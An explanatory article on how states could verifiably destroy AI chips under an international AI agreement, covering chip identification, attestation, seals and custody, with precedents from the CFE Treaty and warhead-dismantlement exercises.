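# Verifiable destruction of AI accelerators and precedents from arms control

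## Why AI chips might be destroyed under an agreement, and what would have to be shown

Verifiable destruction of AI accelerators is a proposed arms-control measure. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. States that agree to pause or cap AI development would destroy some of their AI chips and prove to each other that they had done so. No state is publicly known to have destroyed such chips under a treaty. The existing precedents are the destruction of tanks and aircraft under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and chemical weapons under monitoring by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

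The most explicit treaty text on the subject comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI far more capable than people. It attributes progress in AI to large numbers of specialised chips and better algorithms. People can copy algorithms and carry them in their heads, but chips are expensive objects that sit in buildings and draw a great deal of power, so a treaty can limit their number and inspectors can check it.

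The argument for destroying chips, rather than only guarding them, is that it lengthens breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. A state with intact chips could build one quickly. If the parties had decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving the other parties far longer to intervene. Their draft agreement still lets most chips survive, because they want people to keep using existing AI models and expect strong monitoring to detect cheating. Chips would be destroyed mainly when they broke or became surplus.

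Other proposals would destroy many more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that each side destroy a fraction of its chips. In April 2026 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger went much further and called for dismantling the whole compute supply chain. He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unaccounted-for chips. Krueger expects consumers to lose little apart from AI itself. He also expects the plan to become less effective with each year of delay, as chips accumulate and the means of making them spread.

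### What an AI accelerator is made of

The word "chip" can mean any of several nested objects, and an inspector would have to deal with all of them. The innermost is the die, the single piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a factory builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, typically 300 millimetres across, and a second plant cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and encases the good ones.

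An accelerator needs both a processor die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory that supplies the processor with data. The die and stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, which carries signals between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the interposer as a thin piece of silicon. The die, stacks and interposer together form the package. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has one processor die and six memory stacks, although the most common versions ship with only five stacks switched on.

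The package sits on a printed circuit board. Some boards have their own casing, and others, which Nvidia calls SXM modules, plug directly into a server's motherboard. A standard H100 server holds eight accelerators. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly ships as a rack of 72 accelerators with 36 ordinary processors to manage them.

A treaty would have to define what counts as one chip before anyone declared how many they had. Each Blackwell package contains two processor dies, so two honest officials could count 72 or 144 chips in the same Blackwell rack. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales at six million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, he was counting dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, interprets that figure as three million packages.

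The layers also matter for salvage, the recovery of working parts from an item that counts as destroyed. Memory is the most expensive component of an accelerator. Epoch AI puts its cost at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the 80 gigabytes in an H100 cost roughly $800 to $1,600. If a method cracked the processor die but left the memory working, the memory would still be worth stealing.

### Measuring chips in H100-equivalents

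Accelerators differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents instead of just counting them. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates the figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million.

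The MIRI draft has a legal definition along the same lines. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a "total processing performance" of 15,824. The second figure is the first multiplied by the 16 bits of each number:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Multiplying by the bit length lets the parties compare chips that work at different precisions, since halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed.

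A state that owns a million H100s and a million of those TPUs could keep a promise to destroy half its chips by destroying all the H100s. It would lose only 1 million of its 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of its capacity. An agreement written in H100-equivalents would avoid this problem, but the conversion relies on paper specifications. Epoch AI warns that real performance can diverge from these, so negotiators would probably argue over the conversion rate for every type of chip.

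### Why chips can be counted at all

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

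Electricity use reveals large sites. A single accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws about twice as much as its chips, so a site with 100,000 accelerators needs something like 200 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think sites of this size are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident and estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

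Public totals are much rougher than a treaty would need. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI works out Nvidia's by dividing its reported revenue by estimated prices. That method gives 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators up to October 2025, about 15% below the three million that Huang's statement implies, even though Epoch AI trusts the Nvidia figures most. Most of the uncertainty ranges in its database span a factor of two. Governments could demand invoices and serial numbers, which outsiders lack, but the total would keep growing as they counted. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

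### Article V of the MIRI draft

Article V would require AI chips to be gathered where inspectors can see them. It applies to any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links, or work on a job together. A building could therefore hold two eight-chip H100 servers without being covered, but not three.

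Scher and colleagues derive the threshold of 16 H100s from the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit. Very few private individuals own that many, and a lower threshold would be even harder to police.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must move its clusters into declared facilities and give a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Parties update it at least every 90 days. To move any AI chip, a party must give 14 days' notice and wait for the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors may watch the transfer. The inspectorate can also require chain-of-custody records, which show where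 an item has been and who has held it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for declarations, since it included a table naming the warships that its signatories would scrap. Chips have no names, and the qualifier "where available" implies that some may not have a usable serial number either.

Under paragraph 7, broken, defective and surplus chips continue to count as working chips until the inspectorate has coordinated the certification of their destruction. Parties may destroy AI chips only under oversight and by methods the inspectorate has approved, and a destruction certificate must record the work. Nobody may salvage or resell components without the inspectorate's express permission.

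The rule about broken chips exists because accelerators do fail, and a state that could remove failed chips from the register without proof could also remove working chips and hide them. Unsupervised destruction would cause a similar problem even if it was genuine, because the other parties could not tell whether the missing chips had been destroyed or hidden.

But if an agreement also sets a quota for destruction, the rule that counts dead chips as live ones would let a state send in its failed chips first and give up less real capacity than the certificates show. The draft sets no such quota, so it does not have to solve this problem, though an agreement to cut stocks would.

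The oversight rule in Article V, paragraph 7 applies to AI chips in general, but the register covers only those in clusters above the 16-chip line. Loose chips brought in for destruction would therefore have no register entry to match. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain once the parties have catalogued the clusters.

The draft lets a party render a chip "permanently inoperable" instead of destroying it, but it doesn't define either state or name any method. A note in brackets leaves the details of destruction to an annex that nobody has written.

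Chips might also be destroyed without their owner's consent. One version of the draft treaty is on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to its commentary, gathering chips in known places would make it easier for other parties to destroy them if a state persisted in breaking the treaty. The same passage in the MIRI paper uses the word "disable". An attack of this kind needs no certificate, because proof is a problem only when a state destroys its own chips and wants others to believe it.

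### What a verifier would have to establish

To accept another state's claim that it has destroyed a given part of its chips, a verifier needs evidence for four statements.

1. The items presented are the real declared chips. The declared stock is the set of chips a state has listed for the other parties, with their number, type and place. A cheat would try substitution: present a fake, a dead chip or a lesser chip, and keep the real one. The temptation is strong because the real one is worth tens of thousands of dollars and, under a cap, probably much more.

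2. Nobody swapped them on the way. Inspectors may identify a chip in its data centre and see it destroyed days later in another town. A rack of 72 accelerators is hard to exchange unnoticed, but loose packages fit in a bag, so the danger grows as workers take the equipment apart. The remedy is a chain of custody without a break, with seals and observers to back it.

3. Nobody can restore what remains, or salvage parts from it. The parties need an end-point, an agreed physical state at which an item counts as destroyed. A hole through the circuit board would look convincing in a photograph and might leave the package intact, ready for a new board. For an accelerator the end-point has to cover the processor die and the memory stacks.

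4. The chips destroyed are a known share of all the chips there are. Inspectors at the destruction site cannot settle this, however carefully they watch, because it depends on the hidden stock, the chips a state holds but has not declared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median figure of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Sellers' records would be a poor guide to where those chips are now. If China declared only the other two thirds and destroyed half of that in front of witnesses, every certificate would be accurate and the country would have given up a third of its computing capacity, not a half.

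## Identifying each chip and tracking it to the destruction site

American prosecutors say that smugglers have already shown inspectors fake AI servers in place of real ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes the case against three men. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and the men allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. To satisfy auditors, they allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been. Before an inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce, security cameras filmed two people allegedly using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

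One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

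A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have laboratories, soldering workshops and control of the building. If it had agreed to destroy an H100 that sits in a server with seven others, it could replace the chip with something else while the server is still in the rack, during removal, in transit, or in storage at the destruction site.

### Serial numbers

The parts of an accelerator have separate markings. The server has a sticker on its case. The board inside has its own serial number, on a label and usually also in a small memory chip that software can read. The package on the board typically has factory-etched lettering, but this often identifies a production batch rather than a single chip.

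A matching serial number on a label doesn't prove a chip's identity, because anyone can copy a label. The number stored in the board's memory is a little harder to fake, but a workshop could rewrite it or solder in the memory chip from a genuine board.

The bigger problem is that the processor package can be removed from its board. Repair workshops use hot air to lift a package off one board and then solder it to another. Chinese workshops have done this commercially with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, moving the processors to boards that fit better in servers. A state could take the working package off a registered H100 board, solder a dead package in its place and send the board to be destroyed. The labels on that board would all be genuine, and the working package would go on a new board that no inspector had seen.

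### Keys fused into the die

A better identifier would be part of the die itself, and Nvidia has built one into its accelerators since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. During manufacture, the company burns a private key, a secret number, into tiny fuses in the silicon. Nvidia says the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. The security company Edgeless Systems explains in *Nvidia Hopper H100* that every H100 has a different key. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.

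Nvidia added the keys so that cloud customers could check which machine was handling their data. The process is called attestation, which Nvidia defines as "cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software". Inspectors could use it in this way:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
3. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, and looks for that public key in the register.

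The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer would fail. A correct signature proves that the die with this key is switched on and can reply. It would expose the hot-air trick, because a dead package cannot sign. But the signing circuits are a small part of the die, so the signature doesn't show that the memory stacks or most of the arithmetic units work.

A cheater could present a dummy board with a hidden radio that passes the inspectors' random number to the real chip in another building and sends back the chip's signature. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the chip on their own equipment in a shielded room with no network connection.

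A state could also try to steal the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. The key would also let a fake chip answer an inspector in place of the real one. If each chip has to be opened in a laboratory, extracting its key may cost more than the chip is worth. A design flaw that let software extract keys would be much worse, since it could expose every chip of the same type. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points to SGX, a comparable security feature in Intel's processors that researchers broke repeatedly.

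The certificate is the weakest part politically. If the United States were destroying H100s, China would be relying on an American company to vouch for them, and Washington could order that company to certify keys for cheap dummies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip features. Inspectors could avoid most of this problem by collecting the public keys themselves when the state first declares its chips, and testing then that each chip performs like a real one. After that, they would only need to check that each chip still has the key they recorded, whoever certified it.

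Inspectors would also want to understand the equipment better than outsiders do now. Nvidia has not published specifications for its GPU confidential computing system, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from scattered sources. The identity checks depend on a root of trust built into the processor die, which arrived with Hopper, so a treaty that covered earlier chips such as the A100 would need other evidence for them.

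### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that gives a chip a fingerprint based on random manufacturing variations. One common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern stays mostly the same each time a chip is powered on, but differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer doesn't choose this pattern and would find it very hard to reproduce.

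A chip's fingerprint varies slightly between readings, so inspectors would compare two readings and count the bits that differ. Suppose they read 1,000 cells and two readings of the same chip differ in at most 100. Readings of two different chips would differ in about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 (√(1,000 × ½ × ½)). If inspectors accepted any count below 250, the count for a wrong chip would have to fall about 16 standard deviations below average to pass.

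At least some PUFs can be copied, despite their name. In 2013 Clemens Helmfeier and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin copied the fingerprint of one memory chip onto another by editing the second chip's circuits with an ion beam. This is slow, skilled work, and a state would have to repeat it for every chip it wanted to fake. Ansari considers PUFs a possible way to identify AI chips but says their security and feasibility need more research. Inspectors would also need the manufacturer to let them read the fingerprint, and, as with a cryptographic key, they couldn't use it if the chip won't switch on.

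### Functional tests

Keys and fingerprints show which chip is on the table, while a functional test shows whether it can still do its job. Inspectors could give the accelerator two large grids of random numbers, called matrices, and ask it to multiply them. This is the main operation in training AI models. If each matrix has 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns, the job takes about

2 × 20,000³ = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations

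An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would multiply two 20,000 × 20,000 matrices in about 16 milliseconds. Inspectors can check the answer on a laptop. If the matrices are A and B and the chip returns C, they can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and check that A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 6 × 20,000², or 2.4 billion, operations. In exact arithmetic, a wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, so 20 checks cut the risk to about one in a million. In practice, inspectors would have to allow for rounding errors.

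The inspectors could then fill the memory with random data and read it back. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could not pass for an H100 with 80. Relaying gigabytes of test data by hidden radio is also much harder than relaying a short signature.

A functional test doesn't identify an individual chip, since any working H100 would pass. Inspectors would have to run the test in the same session as attestation. They would also have to run it shortly before destruction, because a state could swap the chip as soon as the test was over.

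### Why a dead chip is the cheapest substitute

To fool a visual inspection, a cheat could make a replica, but a broken H100 would work better because it has the right weight, the right lettering and real silicon, and would look right in an X-ray. It is also worth little more than scrap. Any state with a large stock of accelerators would have a steady supply of broken ones as its chips failed.

How much a state gains by sending failed chips for destruction depends on the accounting. Suppose a state has 1,000 registered chips, 50 of them fail, and it has promised to destroy 100. It sends 50 working chips and the 50 failed ones, relabelled as working chips. The table compares the results under two rules. Under the first, the state can remove failed chips from the register just by declaring that they failed. Under the second, failed chips count as working until inspectors see them destroyed.

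| | State strikes off failed chips itself | Failed chips count as working until destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the register before destruction | 950 | 1,000 |
| Destruction certificates | 100 | 100 |
| Chips on the register afterwards | 850 | 900 |
| Working chips the state really has | 900 | 900 |
| Working chips missing from the register | 50 | 0 |

In the first case, the state ends up with 50 working chips that nobody is monitoring. In the second, the register matches the stock, and the state gained nothing by relabelling, because it could have sent the same 50 chips and admitted they were dead. Paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft adopts the second rule.

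The rule doesn't help with dead chips that were never on the register. A state might have a store of accelerators that failed before the first declaration, or buy broken ones abroad. It could claim that a working registered chip had failed, hand over a dead one under that chip's number and hide the working one. So inspectors should be most suspicious of chips that don't respond. They could ask the state to report failures within days and then tag the broken chips on the spot. They could also compare the number of reported failures with the normal rate for that type. Some failed accelerators would still be identifiable, because the fault may be in the memory or the board while the die can still sign.

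### Proposed chip registers

All of these checks compare a chip with an earlier record of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The next step would be a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip and random audits would check the records.

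Belfield designed this to stop smuggling, and it suits that purpose because a company that might have to pay for a missing chip has a reason to look after it. The incentive is much weaker in a treaty between rivals, where the last recorded holder might be the government that hid the chip.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also propose starting at the factory. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier, in its hardware or linked to its firmware, and a central registry would record its owners, its declared use and every transfer. Certified outside auditors would visit the sites. They compare chips to satellites but admit that chips are harder to track, because factories make millions a year and people can carry them.

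Millions of AI chips are already in use, so inspectors would have to register them where they are now rather than at the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They think this could begin immediately because it requires access but no new technology. Ansari largely agrees. He considers physical inspection ready for use now and a chip registry possible in the near term, but says stronger on-chip mechanisms still need research before they could withstand a hostile state.

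Ansari also argues that governments should ask for hardware that shows evidence of tampering instead of tamper-proof hardware, an approach closer to how nuclear inspectors work. That seems right for destruction, because a chip only has to remain trustworthy until it reaches the shredder, and inspectors could refuse to certify any that showed signs of interference.

### From the rack to the container

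It is best to identify H100s before anyone unplugs them, while they still have power and cooling in the rack and inspectors can run attestation and the functional test on all eight chips in a server. The inspectors would record the eight keys with the serial numbers of the boards and the server.

Technicians would then shut down the server and remove it while the inspectors watched. The server should travel whole, since loose parts are easier to swap. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and a 72-chip Blackwell rack weighs more than a tonne.

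The inspectors would add a tag and seals before the server left the room. A tag identifies an object, and a tamper-indicating seal shows whether somebody has opened it. Like a PUF, a tag can use random physical features. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a missile tag made of tiny reflective crystals in clear resin. Inspectors photograph it with light from several directions, and a forger would have to reproduce the position and angle of every crystal. A tag like this needs no power, so it also works on a dead chip.

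The sealed servers would then go into a container, which the inspectors would also seal. They could travel with the container, and Scher and colleagues also propose giving them timely access to transport hubs.

Remote checks would be of little help while chips are in transit. One method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message, since the message can't travel faster than light. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that this method provides little information during shipping and warehousing. A chip on its way to destruction is switched off for the whole journey, so it can't answer. Avellar also warns that people can stage video inspections or fake the footage with AI. On-site visits are more reliable but take more people and money, so Avellar would reserve them for the riskiest exports. A treaty on destruction would involve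 far fewer journeys than the whole chip trade, so it could probably afford to send an inspector on most of them.

If the container had to wait at a warehouse, the host and the inspectors could each put a lock on the door so that neither could enter alone. Cameras would also cover the door, and the inspectors would hold a copy of the footage.

### How reliable seals are

In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 types of security seal, some of them electronic and many in use for important jobs. They found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat every one, either by opening the seal and closing it again or by replacing it with a copy, without the person who checks it noticing.

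Seals can still be useful, but how well they work depends a great deal on who checks them and how. An inspector who only glances at a seal to see whether it is closed will miss most attacks. One who knows how people attack that model and can compare the seal with a photograph of the original has a much better chance of catching them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, long used small metal seals with random scratches inside the cap. Its staff photographed the scratches before issuing each seal and compared them with the photograph when the seal came back to Vienna. A thief could still cut the seal off but would find it very hard to replace it with an identical one.

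For chips, seals should be the second line of defence, after testing them again on arrival. If a state opened the container and swapped a working H100 for a different one, inspectors would find the wrong key when they retested the chips, even if the seal looked perfect. Chips that can't respond to the test depend almost completely on the seals, which is another reason to move them in a separate container with an inspector beside it. A server case that nobody could open unnoticed would be a stronger option, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

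### What the warhead exercises found

States have practised this kind of custody with nuclear warheads, mostly mock ones. In 2007 Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify a warhead's dismantlement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so the inspectors had to gain confidence in the process without learning how a warhead works.

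The partners swapped roles for a major exercise in Norway in 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that sent the inspectors. The inspectors followed a mock bomb through its dismantlement with seals, tags, cameras and radiation measurements. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access, in which the host escorts inspectors through a secret site and covers what they mustn't see.

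The exercises showed that two countries could agree on these procedures and carry them out. But while seals could show that the object at the end was the same as the object at the start, they couldn't show that it had been a real warhead in the first place. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. To establish that a warhead was genuine, inspectors would have to rely on where they found it, such as on a deployed missile, or take a measurement that the host allowed.

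The U.S. State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, started the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in 2014, and more than 25 countries have taken part. Its members divided warhead dismantlement into 14 steps, from removing the warhead from a missile or aircraft to disposing of its materials, and looked for ways to monitor each one. They concluded in 2017 that multilateral monitoring of dismantlement should be possible, although hard problems remained.

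In 2019 France and Germany tested part of that scheme in an exercise called NuDiVe at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Inspectors from several countries followed a mock warhead into a dismantlement area and checked that no radioactive material left by another route. They couldn't watch the dismantling, because with a real warhead that would reveal the design. France and Germany ran a second exercise in 2022 to improve the procedures.

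Chips avoid the worst of these difficulties. An inspector can solve the initialisation problem by switching the chip on and running a workload on it, which is impossible with a warhead. The inspector can also stay in the room. But there are millions of chips and only thousands of warheads, so a procedure that takes a team several days per item would be far too slow for accelerators.

### Information barriers

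Britain and Norway also built an information barrier, a device that lets inspectors learn the answer to an agreed question without seeing the data behind it. A warhead's radiation can reveal details of its design, so the barrier takes the measurement inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light, for example to indicate whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium.

The host needs to know that the measurement box doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged it to show green every time. One common answer is for the host to supply several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another away to examine.

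Chips need little secrecy during inspection. Nvidia has sold millions of H100s, and a rival laboratory can buy one, cut it open and photograph the circuits, so inspectors can look at a chip, weigh it and X-ray it without learning anything new. The secrets are in what the owner did with the chip. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, pass through the accelerator's memory, but that memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The server's storage drives keep their data, so the owner would remove them first, and the inspectors would check that only drives were removed.

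Some owners would still have secrets to protect, such as an accelerator design that a company has never sold or the way a military connects its chips. In those cases the test equipment could show only a pass or a fail, like the green and red lights. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that almost all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker thinks concerns about inspecting AI chips could become manageable too, if engineers develop inspection methods that protect private data. Inspection should be easier still when the chips are about to be destroyed, because the owner doesn't have to worry that an inspector has sabotaged them, as long as the test equipment never touches the computers that stay behind.

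### Checking the chips on arrival

At the destruction site, the inspectors would compare the container's seals with their photographs and count the servers. Then they would check the tags, server numbers and board numbers against the list they had made at the data centre. They would put some or all of the chips back on a test bench and check the chips' keys again. They would need to test more chips to catch a smaller fraud.

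The value of reconciling departure and arrival records depends on what happens when they don't match. If 800 chips left the data centre and 799 arrived, the missing chip should stay on the register as a working chip and the state should have to explain it. If a chip arrives with the wrong key, the state shouldn't get credit for destroying it, and the inspectors should keep it as evidence. They would also have to recheck earlier shipments that used the same route. Clerks will sometimes copy a number wrongly, so the parties would need a quick way to settle small errors without treating each one as a breach.

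The register should keep each destroyed chip's key permanently. If a chip in any country later responded with that key, inspectors would know that somebody had copied the key or that the original chip had survived.

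## How the CFE Treaty defined a destroyed tank or aircraft

Once inspectors have identified the right object, they need an agreed definition of when it counts as destroyed. The CFE Treaty has detailed definitions for five kinds of weapon. Sixteen NATO countries and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris in November 1990. Its main aim, according to NTI, was to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe less likely. It limited each alliance's forces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

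The eastern countries had to get rid of 34,665 items, and NATO had to get rid of 12,914, mostly equipment that had belonged to East Germany. These figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, which reproduces a chapter from the history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the agency that ran the American inspections.

In the treaty, "reduction" means taking an item off the count by an agreed method, usually destruction. The rules are in a separate document, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists.

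### What counted as a tank

A state had to bring each tank to a declared reduction site as a "complete assembly" of hull, turret and main gun. The gun included the tube, the breech at the rear, where the crew loads the shell, and the trunnions, the pins on which the gun tilts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an American commentary on the protocol, says the rule was meant to stop states from presenting parts collected from derelict tanks as real tanks they had already taken apart.

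The rule caused trouble almost immediately. In October 1992 an American team went to Dąbrowa Górnicza in Poland to inspect 43 T-55 tanks and found them already in pieces, with the parts in stacks. The team's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher, recorded an "ambiguity", the treaty's term for an unresolved doubt, because his inspectors couldn't tell whether the parts came from 43 tanks or from a store of spares. The Poles replied that stacked parts were easier to transport and smash. The team recorded the components' serial numbers, watched for three days and confirmed that the Poles had destroyed all 43 tanks. Poland later began presenting whole vehicles to inspectors.

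Other cases depended on paperwork. In Hungary, 18 old T-34 tanks arrived without breech blocks, the parts that close the rear of the gun. The Hungarians produced documents showing that a factory had destroyed 86 such blocks in 1989, before the treaty existed, and Gallagher accepted the documents. In Slovakia, 10 of 38 armoured personnel carriers had no turret, although the photographs the parties had exchanged showed one. The hosts said one version of the vehicle had never had a turret, and the parties eventually added that version to their list of types.

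American team leaders declared only four ambiguities in 110 reduction missions, according to the agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists website. All four concerned the condition of the vehicles on arrival, not whether they had been sufficiently destroyed.

### Four ways to destroy a tank

A state could choose among four methods, and could change its choice from one tank to the next. The most detailed was severing, or cutting the tank up:

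1. Remove the special equipment on the chassis that operates the weapons.
2. Take off the turret.
3. Weld the breech block to the breech ring around it in at least two places, or cut through one side of the ring.
4. Cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring.
5. Cut off one of the trunnions and its mount in the turret.
6. Cut two pieces out of the rim of the hole where the turret sits. Each piece must span at least 60 degrees of the circle and measure at least 200 millimetres from the inside edge outwards.
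7. Cut away the parts of the hull, on both sides, that contain the openings for the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks.

According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the aim was to take away a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. Steps 3 to 5 ruin the gun, step 6 makes it hard to fit another turret, and step 7 leaves the tracks with nothing to drive them.

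To destroy a tank with explosives, workers had to fire charges in the gun, hull and turret at the same moment. The blast had to crack and distort the hull and turret, split the gun tube and destroy at least one road wheel station. For deformation, a press had to squeeze the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower, and workers also had to cut the gun tube and disable the breech. For smashing, a crane had to drop a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places, the turret had cracked in at least one, and the gun tube was visibly cracked or bent.

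Most states used cutting torches to destroy equipment. Poland preferred an eight-ton wrecking ball, and the director of the Polish verification centre said the pad underneath had to be made of a special material. An ordinary surface broke after three or four drops, so the Poles patented their own. NATO countries tested explosives and got poor results. Heating the metal before pressing it worked but cost too much, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and states used neither method for their reductions.

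### Aircraft, helicopters and artillery

For a combat aircraft, the state had to present only the fuselage. Workers cut it into three parts, making one cut just in front of the cockpit and the other near where the wings join. Neither cut could fall on an assembly joint, where the factory had joined two sections, because a fuselage cut there would be much easier to put back together. A state could instead crush the fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30%.

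Attack helicopters had the tail boom cut off, again with the assembly joint in the severed piece, and lost at least two transmission mounts.

States had to destroy both the tube and the breech of an artillery piece. Some guns have replaceable tubes, so a state that destroyed only the tube could have fitted a spare and used the gun again. The negotiators were looking for parts that a weapon needed to work and that a state could not easily replace.

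### A fixed result and a free choice of tool

The protocol specified what the wreck had to look like but let each state use any technology to get that result. For example, the American commentary says a state could use either plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the damage met the standard. A country that couldn't afford a hydraulic press could use a gas torch instead.

This division made inspection cheaper. All reductions were open to inspection without quotas, and states could not refuse. A state announced each reduction period at least 15 days before it began, and the period lasted 30 to 90 days. Inspectors could stay throughout, but the Federation of American Scientists history calls this impractical and an unnecessary expense. Usually a team came at the start, recorded serial numbers or put its own marks on the vehicles, and perhaps watched one or two being destroyed. That team or another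 returned at the end to compare the numbers on the wreckage with the list and check the cuts. Inspectors did not have to watch the cutting, because they could still measure the stump of a gun tube weeks later.

Verification depended on the host state keeping the wreckage until the inspectors returned. In 1993 an American officer led a team to Trenčín in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armoured personnel carriers. A Hungarian team had already confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier, and the American officer's team had no definite proof of what had happened to those 44. Other NATO teams had the same problem, because eastern states were inspecting one another and the hosts then scrapped the remains. NATO responded by offering eastern inspectors places on its own teams and sharing its inspection database.

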